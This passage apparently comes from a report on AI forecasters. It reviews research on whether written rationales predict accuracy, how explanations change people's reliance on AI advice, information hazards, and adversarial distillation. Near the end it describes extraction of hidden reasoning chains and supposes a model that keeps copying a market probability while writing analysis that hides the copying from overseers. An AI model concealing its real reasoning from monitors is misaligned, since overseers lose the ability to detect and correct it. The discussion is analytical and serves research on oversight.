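The composite score is most useful for judging a person who has written something but has no track record yet. AI forecasters seldom lack a track record for long, because a developer can build one within a few months by running the forecaster on hundreds of short-term questions.

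### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, the organisers had other forecasters rate the usefulness of some rationales from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had already forecast the same questions, so they were better prepared than most readers would be. Across 5,190 rationales, average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the composite score.

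The ratings were strongly correlated with length (0.62 with the square root of the word count), but length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts (−0.03 in this sample). Raters also gave factual writing more credit than its link with accuracy justified, and they barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast after accounting for the other patterns.

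Individual raters often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.33 between pairs who had rated many of the same rationales. But each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging them should cancel most of that noise. The weak result probably comes from what the raters agreed on, including their preference for long rationales.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the raters, because GPT-4o saw the probability and they did not. They could not judge whether a rationale fitted its probability, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight in the composite score. A reader of a published forecast sees both the rationale and the probability, and might do better.

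When the researchers averaged each forecaster's results instead, accuracy had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings and 0.50 with the composite score, but with only 141 forecasters the difference was not statistically significant. Length was also less misleading at this level. In the full tournament data, people who wrote more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), presumably because they put in more effort. A long rationale is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is diligent, but not that the forecast is good.

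### A test on new questions

GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events, and the model might have given reasoning a lower score because it led to a wrong answer. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to a later experiment, whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the training data ended. Participants gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities, and rated how helpful each other's rationales were for updating their own forecasts.

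The composite score still performed well, with correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. Human ratings did much better than before on single forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19, slightly but significantly higher than the composite score's. Length was still the best single predictor of those ratings. For forecasters, the composite score remained clearly ahead of human ratings, which had a correlation of 0.33.

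The tournament result of 0.07 therefore does not show that people are generally very bad at judging rationales. Asking raters "did this help you?" may work better than asking them to apply a checklist, but the forecasting questions, the participants and the measure of accuracy also differed. The more consistent finding is that neither people's ratings of a rationale nor its composite score is a good guide to the accuracy of a single forecast.

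### When the writer is an AI

People wrote all these rationales, mostly before language models could. A person who cites a base rate has usually had to find or estimate one, so the citation is some evidence of the work behind the forecast. A language model can add a base rate, a counterargument and a list of uncertainties to any forecast with almost no effort. It can also write 2,000 words as easily as 35, so the length of its rationale isn't evidence of effort either.

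Some of the correlation of 0.19 must come from differences between people, since better forecasters write better rationales and also give more accurate probabilities. If the importer is comparing forecasts from a single AI system, those differences are absent, so the quality of a rationale would help her only if the system wrote worse rationales when its forecasts were worse.

Prompting a model to reason well may do little to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions with a plain request for a probability, then repeated them with 37 other prompts. These gave instructions such as starting from a base rate, listing pros and cons, or imagining that the forecast had failed. None of the 37 significantly improved accuracy. Asking for base rates looked most promising, with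 Brier scores about 0.01 better, but this could have been chance.

Two prompts made the forecasts significantly worse, and one of them asked for Bayesian reasoning, the textbook method for updating on evidence. That prompt raised the Brier score by 0.03. Its forecasts were also further from 50%, by an average of 20 points compared with 13 for the plain request, so the reasoning may have made them more extreme without making them better informed. These models are old and received no news articles. Still, these results suggest that readers should have been wary of a rationale full of likelihood ratios, though many would have found it impressive.

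Structured reasoning can make forecasts more accurate when it is used to calculate the probability. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent calculate a starting probability from a quantitative model where a suitable one existed, such as a model of share price movements. The agent then chose an odds multiplier for each relevant fact that the model left out, and a formula combined the multipliers with the starting probability. Compared with an agent that searched and then weighed the evidence in prose, this method lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

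The new method also changed what the agent searched for and had it run code, so the explicit formula may not explain all of the improvement. Because the method gives every forecast the same tidy layout, readers can't use the layout to tell the system's good forecasts from its bad ones.

### Grading the models' reasoning

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) graded AI rationales directly. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives each model the same news sources and market prices for events on Kalshi. For a sample of 100 events, another model (Claude Sonnet 4) graded the written reasoning from 1 to 5 on how well it chose sources, extracted evidence, combined it, turned the result into a probability and recognised uncertainty. The Brier scores in the last column come from all 1,367 events.

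| Model | Sources | Evidence | Combining evidence | Fit between reasoning and number | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

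The model with the best grades for reasoning was the most accurate, and the one with the worst grades was the least accurate. The rankings in between matched less closely, with Gemini second on reasoning but fourth on accuracy. Across all 11 models and settings that the researchers graded, the correlation between average grade and Brier score was −0.87, meaning that better grades went with better forecasts. Without the three lowest-graded models, the correlation is about −0.6, which could be due to chance with only eight models left. As with the human rationales, the grades were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for ranking strong ones.

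The four better models differed little in their sources and evidence and more in how they combined the evidence, which is where GPT-5 had its largest lead. This is awkward for readers, because sources are the easiest part of a rationale to check.

In one example, two models read the same ten articles about a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. GPT-4o put the probability of a draw at 20%, citing Madrid's uncertain defence and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it at 13%, citing the same problems but giving more weight to the injury of Al Hilal's striker. Both explanations are sensible, and a reader can't tell from them which probability is better.

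People who graded 170 of the rationales without seeing the model's grades differed from the model by only about 0.4 points on average. But most models' average grades fall between 3 and 4, so a careless grader who gave everything a 3 or a 4 would also have come close. Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard, because the tournament raters preferred longer rationales.

Yang and colleagues also found that the prompt used to draw out this structured reasoning made no significant difference to any model's Brier score, and they concluded that it mainly produced a structured summary. Similarly, when Sarfati and colleagues removed the reasoning altogether, most answers stayed the same. A developer could therefore make a model's rationales look better without improving its forecasts.

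Good forecasting can even lower the grade for fit. In the Federal Reserve example, a grader who read the runs would find that their 64% average fits them better than the corrected 70%.

### Judging the evidence in hindsight

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *WorldReasoner*, whether correct AI forecasts rest on better evidence. They gave six models questions about events that had already happened, but let the models search only articles published before a chosen date. Afterwards, another AI system gathered sources that explained the outcome and listed the events that had mattered most. The researchers could then calculate what share of a forecast's sources turned out to be relevant.

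With ordinary search, the share was almost the same for correct forecasts (63.7%) and incorrect ones (61.5%). The gap widened to 62.6% against 48.0% when the models also had to draw a diagram of causes and effects. In that setting, correct forecasts also identified slightly more of the key events (10.8% against 8.0%). But the models chose the right answer less often with diagrams (64.4%) than without them (68.8%). For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the incorrect forecasts had the more relevant sources.

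The list of relevant sources is imperfect, since human checkers accepted only 68% of the events that the AI system proposed for its timelines. More importantly for the importer, nobody can draw up such a list until the outcome is known, so she would have to guess which sources will matter. Even perfect guesses would barely have distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones in the ordinary search setting.

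None of these studies graded several hundred rationales from one AI system without hindsight and then checked whether the better-argued forecasts were more accurate. Yang and colleagues had grades and outcomes for individual forecasts but published only averages for each model. A new study could start with the sixty markers, which cost less than a cent per rationale to apply with GPT-4o. Until someone reports a result, the importer has reason to trust an AI forecast less if its rationale contradicts its probability or ignores an obvious base rate, but little reason to trust one more because it is well argued.

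## Do readers judge better when they see the reasons?

A polished rationale is poor evidence that a forecast is accurate, but people may still judge forecasts better when they see one. The importer might notice that the stock figures behind a forecast of a Norvanian rice ban are out of date, and rightly give the forecast less weight. But a fluent rationale might also lead her to follow a forecast she would otherwise have questioned.

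A published forecast can influence a reader in two ways. Seeing the probability pulls her own estimate towards it, and reading the reasons may then persuade her to move her estimate further in that direction or back again. If the developer leaves out the reasons, only the second influence goes away.

### The pull of a number

Psychologists call the first influence *anchoring*. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant.

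An AI forecast usually contains some information, so moving towards it can be sensible. Experiments on advice measure the move in three steps. A person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives a revised estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the importer puts the chance of a ban at 15%, sees the AI's 35% and revises her estimate to 21%. The weight is (21 − 15) / (35 − 15) = 0.3. If she then reads the rationale and revises her estimate to 29%, the weight rises to 0.7. Seeing the probability raised her estimate by 6 points, and reading the rationale raised it by another 8.

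Giving the AI's forecast a higher weight may be justified. If the reader's errors and the AI's are unrelated and typically the same size, the best weight is 0.5, a plain average. If the errors are still unrelated but hers are typically twice as large, the best weight is 0.8. People in advice experiments often move only part of the way towards the advice, so a rationale that brings them closer to a good forecaster's estimate could improve their own. But the reader would gain most from a rationale that moved her towards the AI's good forecasts and away from its bad ones.

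Numerical advice can change people's forecasts substantially even when it comes without reasons. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who makes forecasts, receives numerical advice and then makes final forecasts. In rounds with numbers from two AI systems, people gave only about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. A company that withholds its reasons to avoid influencing readers will therefore probably still influence them.

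Liu and Sinchaisri also show how an adviser could exploit this pull. Suppose an adviser believes the right answer is 35% and expects readers to average its number with a chatbot's 55%. If it publishes 15%, the average is 35%. The researchers tried a rule of this kind in the game, and people's final forecasts had smaller errors on average than with unadjusted advice. It would be a bad rule for published forecasts, because a reader who never asked the chatbot would see only the 15% and couldn't tell from the number alone that it had been adjusted.

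### Adding reasons to a prediction

An experiment that measures what the reasons add has to show everyone the AI's prediction and only some people the reasons. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 320 people. Each person read short profiles and judged either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Three others also read an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

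The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44), but they differed in *reliance*, which is how often people follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations affected reliance less, perhaps because readers found them overdone, but they made people slower to decide.

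A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, suggests that much of the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions. This can cancel out the benefit of following the AI more often, even though it was right about 70% of the time. For example, suppose that 70 of 100 predictions are right, and that explanations raise the share of right predictions that people follow from 85% to 88% and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 67%. People then gain 2.1 correct answers from the right predictions and lose 2.1 from the wrong ones.

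Participants in this experiment also found out after every answer whether they had been right, so they could work out how much to trust the AI. Readers of forecasts lack this advantage because they have to wait for the outcome, which the importer won't know until June.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separately measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation on the same people. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

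The explanation therefore made students more confident in answers that were no more accurate. The increase in confidence was small, and a study of 27 people could easily miss a modest change in accuracy. But the pattern is worrying for forecasts, because someone more confident in the same estimate may bet more on it or stop looking for more evidence.

A follow-up with 100 students had similar results. Those who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with any kind of AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference compared with showing its answer alone.

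### When explanations did help

The same researchers then found a large benefit on a different task. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on six.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
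| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and catch its wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were right more often than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answers would have done better by following it every time.

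A difference of 24 points is hard to dismiss, even with only 20 students in each group and a probable copying mistake in the paper, which gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for catching errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have worked better here because the questions and the explanations were both in words, whereas students had to translate the explanations of visual puzzles back into shapes. They add that the AI models and the quality of the explanations differed between the studies. Another likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who doubts a step in the explanation can check it against the passage.

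A rationale for a rice-ban forecast is only partly like this. The importer can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and can see, for example, that two bans in five similar years don't support a forecast of 90%. But she can't tell from the text whether the official behind the three newspaper reports was telling the truth. Reasons should help her notice faulty inferences more than false or missing facts, although nobody has tested this on forecasts.

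### Readers who know something the AI does not

In theory, reasons are most useful to readers who have some evidence of their own. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied such readers in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* and found that seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust it more but use less of what only they knew.

The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either education or experience in the formula that set the right answers. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw only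 the recommendation, some also saw a brief piece of the AI's reasoning, and others saw a long one.

When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Shortening the reasoning did not significantly reduce the problem.

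Chen and colleagues conclude that people who saw the reasoning made less use of what only they knew. Part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each improvement is the difference in accuracy between the first 20 candidates and the last 20, and seeing the reasoning made people a little more accurate on the first 20, when following the AI was a good idea. That alone would shrink the improvement. The higher agreement with the AI on the last 20 is better evidence that people deferred too much.

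The experiment also didn't test the main benefit that reasons are supposed to have for such readers, which is showing them what the AI has already counted. Participants knew from the start which rating the AI lacked, so they couldn't learn anything from its reasoning about the overlap between its information and theirs. The importer usually doesn't know what the AI lacks, so the line on the monsoon could still help her, but three paragraphs on rice stocks might just make her less inclined to use what her meteorologist told her.

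### Who switches to a wrong answer

Readers also differ in how easily an explanation persuades them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. People gave a first answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one, so the researchers could see whether they switched when the AI disagreed with them. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases.

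Text explanations barely helped people without AI experience tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. They avoided more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected about half of its useful corrections.

These results are exploratory and come from a study the researchers designed for another purpose. The people who saw no explanation took part in an earlier round with a different AI system, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference between them and the people who read it. The comparison between right and wrong advice does not have this problem, because the same people received both.

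Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction. They had little reason to read on, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, participants spent only about half as long on the AI's answer when it agreed with theirs.

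This habit is risky for the importer when she and the AI share a mistake. If both relied on the same false newspaper report, the AI's number will look about right to her, and she may never read the line that names the source.

Writing down an estimate first might make her less likely to adopt the AI's too readily. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% when they had the most. But resisting the AI is only useful when it is wrong, and neither study shows that people resisted at those times. The hiring managers also decided first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

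### Arguments for one side or both

A rationale can change people's minds without giving them any evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the best answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer, such as that bedrooms are quiet, and one against it, such as that many people share theirs, but neither added any facts about the person in the question.

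The table gives the average change in rating compared with no argument, for the best answer and for a wrong one. The researchers used one set of questions about social situations and one about general common sense.

| Argument shown | Best answer, social | Best answer, general | Wrong answer, social | Wrong answer, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
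| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, but they made the best answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, listeners wonder whether it is merely plausible. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study. If the effect is real and applies to forecasts, a long defence of a 97% forecast could make readers doubt it.

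Showing both arguments narrowed the gap between readers' average ratings of good and bad answers, from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the general ones.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments on harder questions. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, three of which the AI had got right. Everyone gave a probability for each answer, questioned the AI in a chat and then gave a new probability. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

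Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the AI. Their probabilities moved towards its answer by an average of 1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60 for everyone else. At those averages, someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after reading both arguments and at 83% otherwise. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

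However, people who had read the arguments had no significant advantage over the full set of questions. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for people who had not read them and 75% for the AI alone. Their Brier scores were 14% worse, which matters for the importer, who needs a good probability and not just a yes or no.

The most likely explanation is that two-sided arguments made people doubt the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If an AI is right three times out of four, doubting all its answers will usually cause more errors than it prevents. A rationale that gives equal space to both sides could similarly push readers towards 50%, which would be especially harmful when the forecast is a well-founded 2%. Arguments against a forecast should probably come with some indication of how much weight they deserve.

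In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people research an AI's long answers online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Links in a rationale let readers check the AI's claims, but readers may use them mainly to find support for what the AI has already told them.

### How certain the text sounds

A single sentence expressing confidence or doubt can change how often people accept an AI's answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people AI answers to factual questions, together with the reasoning. People accepted the answer 96% of the time when the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when the sentence expressed doubt. The researchers assigned these sentences themselves, so the wording gave no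 information about whether the answer was right.

People noticed faulty reasoning but usually accepted the answer anyway. One explanation placed Miami in California before correctly concluding that the city is not on the West Coast. Across the study, people accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning and 94% of those with sound reasoning. Many probably knew some of the answers already, which would limit the effect of any wording.

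Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. People saw it at once, after a short delay or only if they clicked a button, and the timing made no significant difference. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group without reasoning, so it shows how wording changes the effect of reasons but not whether to give them.

The line "Confidence in this judgment is moderate" in the Norvania forecast could influence the importer in the same way. To check whether such lines are worth including, a developer can compare the scores of forecasts labelled high, moderate and low confidence. If the scores are similar, the labels only change how readers feel about the number.

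### Experiments on real forecasts

Almost none of these tasks were forecasts of future events. The researchers knew the answers, and people usually had to choose one option. Readers of probability forecasts can't easily learn from single outcomes when to trust the AI. Several of the samples were also small. The results are a reason to expect that explanations will increase reliance on AI forecasts, but they don't show by how much.

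The clearest evidence from real forecasting concerns numbers without written reasons. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports on a competition in which 1,085 people forecast 398 real questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who could see forecasts from statistical models did better than those who saw only historical data, so being influenced by a number seems to have helped in this case.

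*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on forecasting with a language model. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to predict six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was not allowed to give forecasts.

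Both groups with GPT-4 Turbo did better than the control group. Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the two was not significant, but one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference.

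Surprisingly, the assistant helped even though it was so inaccurate. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of refugees and migrants, its answer was almost six times too high. It probably helped because many people didn't know the right order of magnitude. Some of their answers were so extreme that group averages differed by up to a factor of a thousand on certain questions, and the researchers had to change their planned treatment of outliers. Someone whose guess is a thousand times too low can benefit from an estimate that is six times too high. Probabilities can't be off by that much, so the importer should not assume that a bad probability would help her too.

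The experiment also can't show whether reasons helped. The assistants gave numbers, arguments and forecasting advice, and they ran on a stronger model than the control group's. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have needed another group that saw only GPT-4 Turbo's numbers.

Data may already exist on whether people forecast better after seeing reasons without a probability. In the forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, people rated rationales without seeing the probabilities and could then revise their own forecasts. The organisers had chosen rationales about twice as long as usual, but the forecasts behind them were about as accurate as the rest. Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse whether the revisions improved people's forecasts.

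No one seems to have published a study that shows some people only an AI's probability for a future event, shows others the same probability with the reasons, and scores everyone's final forecasts. A good version would show four groups the probability, the reasons, both or neither. Everyone would give an estimate first, so that the researchers could measure how far the probability and the reasons each moved people's forecasts and whether the change improved their Brier scores.

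Researchers running the test should deliberately make some forecasts worse, for example by hiding an important article from the AI, to see whether the reasons help people notice. They should also give some participants evidence that the AI lacks, because theory and the hiring experiment suggest opposite results for these people. Many participants may skip the reasons, so the researchers should record how long each person spends reading them.

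## What harm can published reasons do?

A published rationale reaches more people than its developer had in mind, and a few of them may want the forecast to come true.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists many ways this can happen but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. Showing that a forecast's rationale is an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify withholding it.

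Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to forecasts. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea whose details a capable person could work out alone. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already public. It probably matters most for AI forecasters, since they mostly search public sources. A model that picks out the three important sources from 212 public ones saves someone who intends harm a lot of reading, even though it reveals no secrets.

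### A forecast about a water utility

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance that a certain regional water utility will suffer a serious cyberattack this year. The utility and all the figures are invented. The forecaster could publish this at several levels of detail:

| What it publishes | What an attacker gains | What the utility gains |
|---|---|---|
| "30%" | A reason to try this utility before one rated at 5% | A reason to spend more on security or insurance, but no idea where to start |
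| "30%, three times the usual rate, because of old equipment" | A rough idea of what to look for | An argument for a bigger budget and a reason to inspect its equipment |
| "30%", with the name of the weak system and the date of its replacement | A target and a deadline | The repair to make first |

Each extra detail helps both the attacker and the utility, so the result depends on who can act sooner. Suppose one of the utility's 20 systems is weak and checking each takes a week. An attacker who has to search needs about ten weeks on average to find the weak system and two more to prepare. The utility needs six weeks to replace it once it knows which one it is. If the forecaster tells only the utility, the utility finishes about six weeks before the attacker is ready. If the forecaster publishes the evidence chain, the attacker can skip the search and is ready four weeks before the utility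 finishes.

The forecaster should therefore send the reasons to the utility and publish them only after the repair, if at all. But an attacker may be able to buy the same forecast, as the colds forecast cost only $8. Keeping the reasons off a public page achieves little if the system will write them again for anyone who asks. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict which questions the system will answer or who may use it.

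Visibly withholding evidence can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. If a company publishes forecasts for fifty utilities and marks one "evidence withheld for security reasons", attackers learn which utility to examine. It would be better to omit the same kind of evidence from all fifty forecasts.

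Published reasons are dangerous when somebody wants the event to happen and could use them to bring it about. Most forecasts don't need special care. Nobody can use the reasons behind a Federal Reserve forecast to cut interest rates, or the reasons behind a forecast about colds to spread them.

### Sources who could be identified

Published reasons can also expose the people who supplied the information. Suppose the food importer gives her AI forecaster private notes, and the rationale reports that "a participant in Tuesday's cabinet meeting says four ministers favour a ban". If the cabinet has twelve members, the government has a short list of suspects. The rationale for a forecast of whether a company will default could likewise reveal a customer's payment records.

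A developer can remove such details from the rationale, but the full chain of thought may still contain them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, warns that extracting a model's hidden reasoning can reveal information that the model withheld from its answer. Similarly, writing only "old equipment" in the rationale doesn't protect the water utility if the chain of thought published beside it names the system.

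Even a probability published without reasons can expose a source. If a public forecast of a rice ban jumps from 35% to 80% an hour after a secret cabinet meeting, the ministers will know that somebody talked. Waiting a day to update the forecast would make the leak harder to trace but leave the forecast out of date in the meantime.

Many AI forecasts rely only on published articles, so they have no confidential source to protect. When a forecast does use one, the developer can usually describe the source's quality without identifying it, for example as "an official with direct access whose earlier reports were accurate". Readers can then still judge how strong the evidence is.

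### Showing people what to plant

According to the Norvania forecast's line on indicators, the probability would rise if the state grain agency began buying rice. This helps the importer decide what to watch, but a trader who would profit from fears of a ban could also use it to choose which rumour to start.

Such a rumour could well work, since the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested usually adopted planted evidence. But they put their false articles directly into its input, whereas the trader would first have to get a false report into the search results. If the report then raised the forecast from 35% to 60%, importers who buy early when it exceeds 50% would place their orders, and the trader could sell to them at a higher price.

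Withholding the reasons only partly protects against this, because anyone who can paste text into a question can find out what changes the probability by asking the question with and without a particular paragraph.

Withholding the reasons for a forecast also makes a false report harder to spot. If the importer sees that the forecast rose because of an article on a website she has never heard of, she can quickly dismiss the article. If she sees only that the probability rose from 35% to 60%, she will probably assume that something has happened in Norvania. The sources a forecast has already used are therefore worth publishing even when manipulation is likely. Publishing a list of what would change the forecast next is riskier, so a developer could share that list only with customers it knows.

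### Reasoning as training material for rivals

Competitors can use published reasoning to copy the model that wrote it. In *distillation*, a developer prompts one model and trains another on its responses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, a developer uses somebody else's model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the chain of thought as a prime target because it reflects how a model reasons its way to an answer.

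Developers say they hide their models' reasoning partly for safety. The Forum warns that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, stresses the risk to cybersecurity. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) summarises the company's evidence. OpenAI trained "student" models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries. OpenAI also reports that in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

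During 2026, distillation also became a dispute between the United States and China. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of targeting Claude. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of them to one company, MiniMax. OpenAI reported a campaign, beginning in early July, whose operators manipulated conversations to make its models reproduce their hidden reasoning. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Reuters also reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

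Hiding the reasoning protects revenue as well as safety, and the companies' stated reasons do not show how much each motive matters. The safety argument is weaker for a forecaster than for a model that can find security flaws, because copying a model that forecasts rice bans would mainly hurt its developer's profits. However, many forecasters run on general models, so their full reasoning could reveal more than forecasting skill.

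O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it, because it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This argument works well for agents that can delete files or spend money, but it is weaker for forecasts. The importer mainly needs a case she can check, and the full reasoning may not show what produced the number.

Developers who want to publish a model's reasoning could make it less useful for copying the model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities with which a model picks each next word, so that its reasoning teaches other models less while the model itself performs about as well. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the reasoning afterwards, either to spoil it as training material or to embed a watermark.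 But these methods alter the text for reasons unrelated to the forecast, which would make it even less reliable as an account of how the model reached its forecast.

A short rationale avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's experiment does not show that summaries are useless to a copier, but they were less useful than exact reasoning, and a list of sources and assumptions probably reveals even less. Rivals can also learn from the probabilities alone, so a company that publishes thousands of them gives away training data even if it never explains one. A good forecaster's 70% is available at once and is a less noisy training signal than the outcome, which may take months to arrive and shows only whether the event happened.

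### Reasoning written to please

Showing customers the full chain of thought gives a developer a motive to make it pleasant to read, which could spoil it for safety researchers, who read it to look for deception and other misbehaviour. Some of these researchers have warned that if training rewards reasoning for how it looks to readers, a model may learn to stop writing down the parts people dislike while still acting on them.

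A forecasting model's chain of thought might include the sentence "The market is at 70%, so I'll go with 70%." An overseer would be glad to see this, but a customer paying for independent analysis might give it one star. After enough training on customers' ratings, the model might still copy the market's probability but write several paragraphs of good analysis that hide the copying from the overseer.

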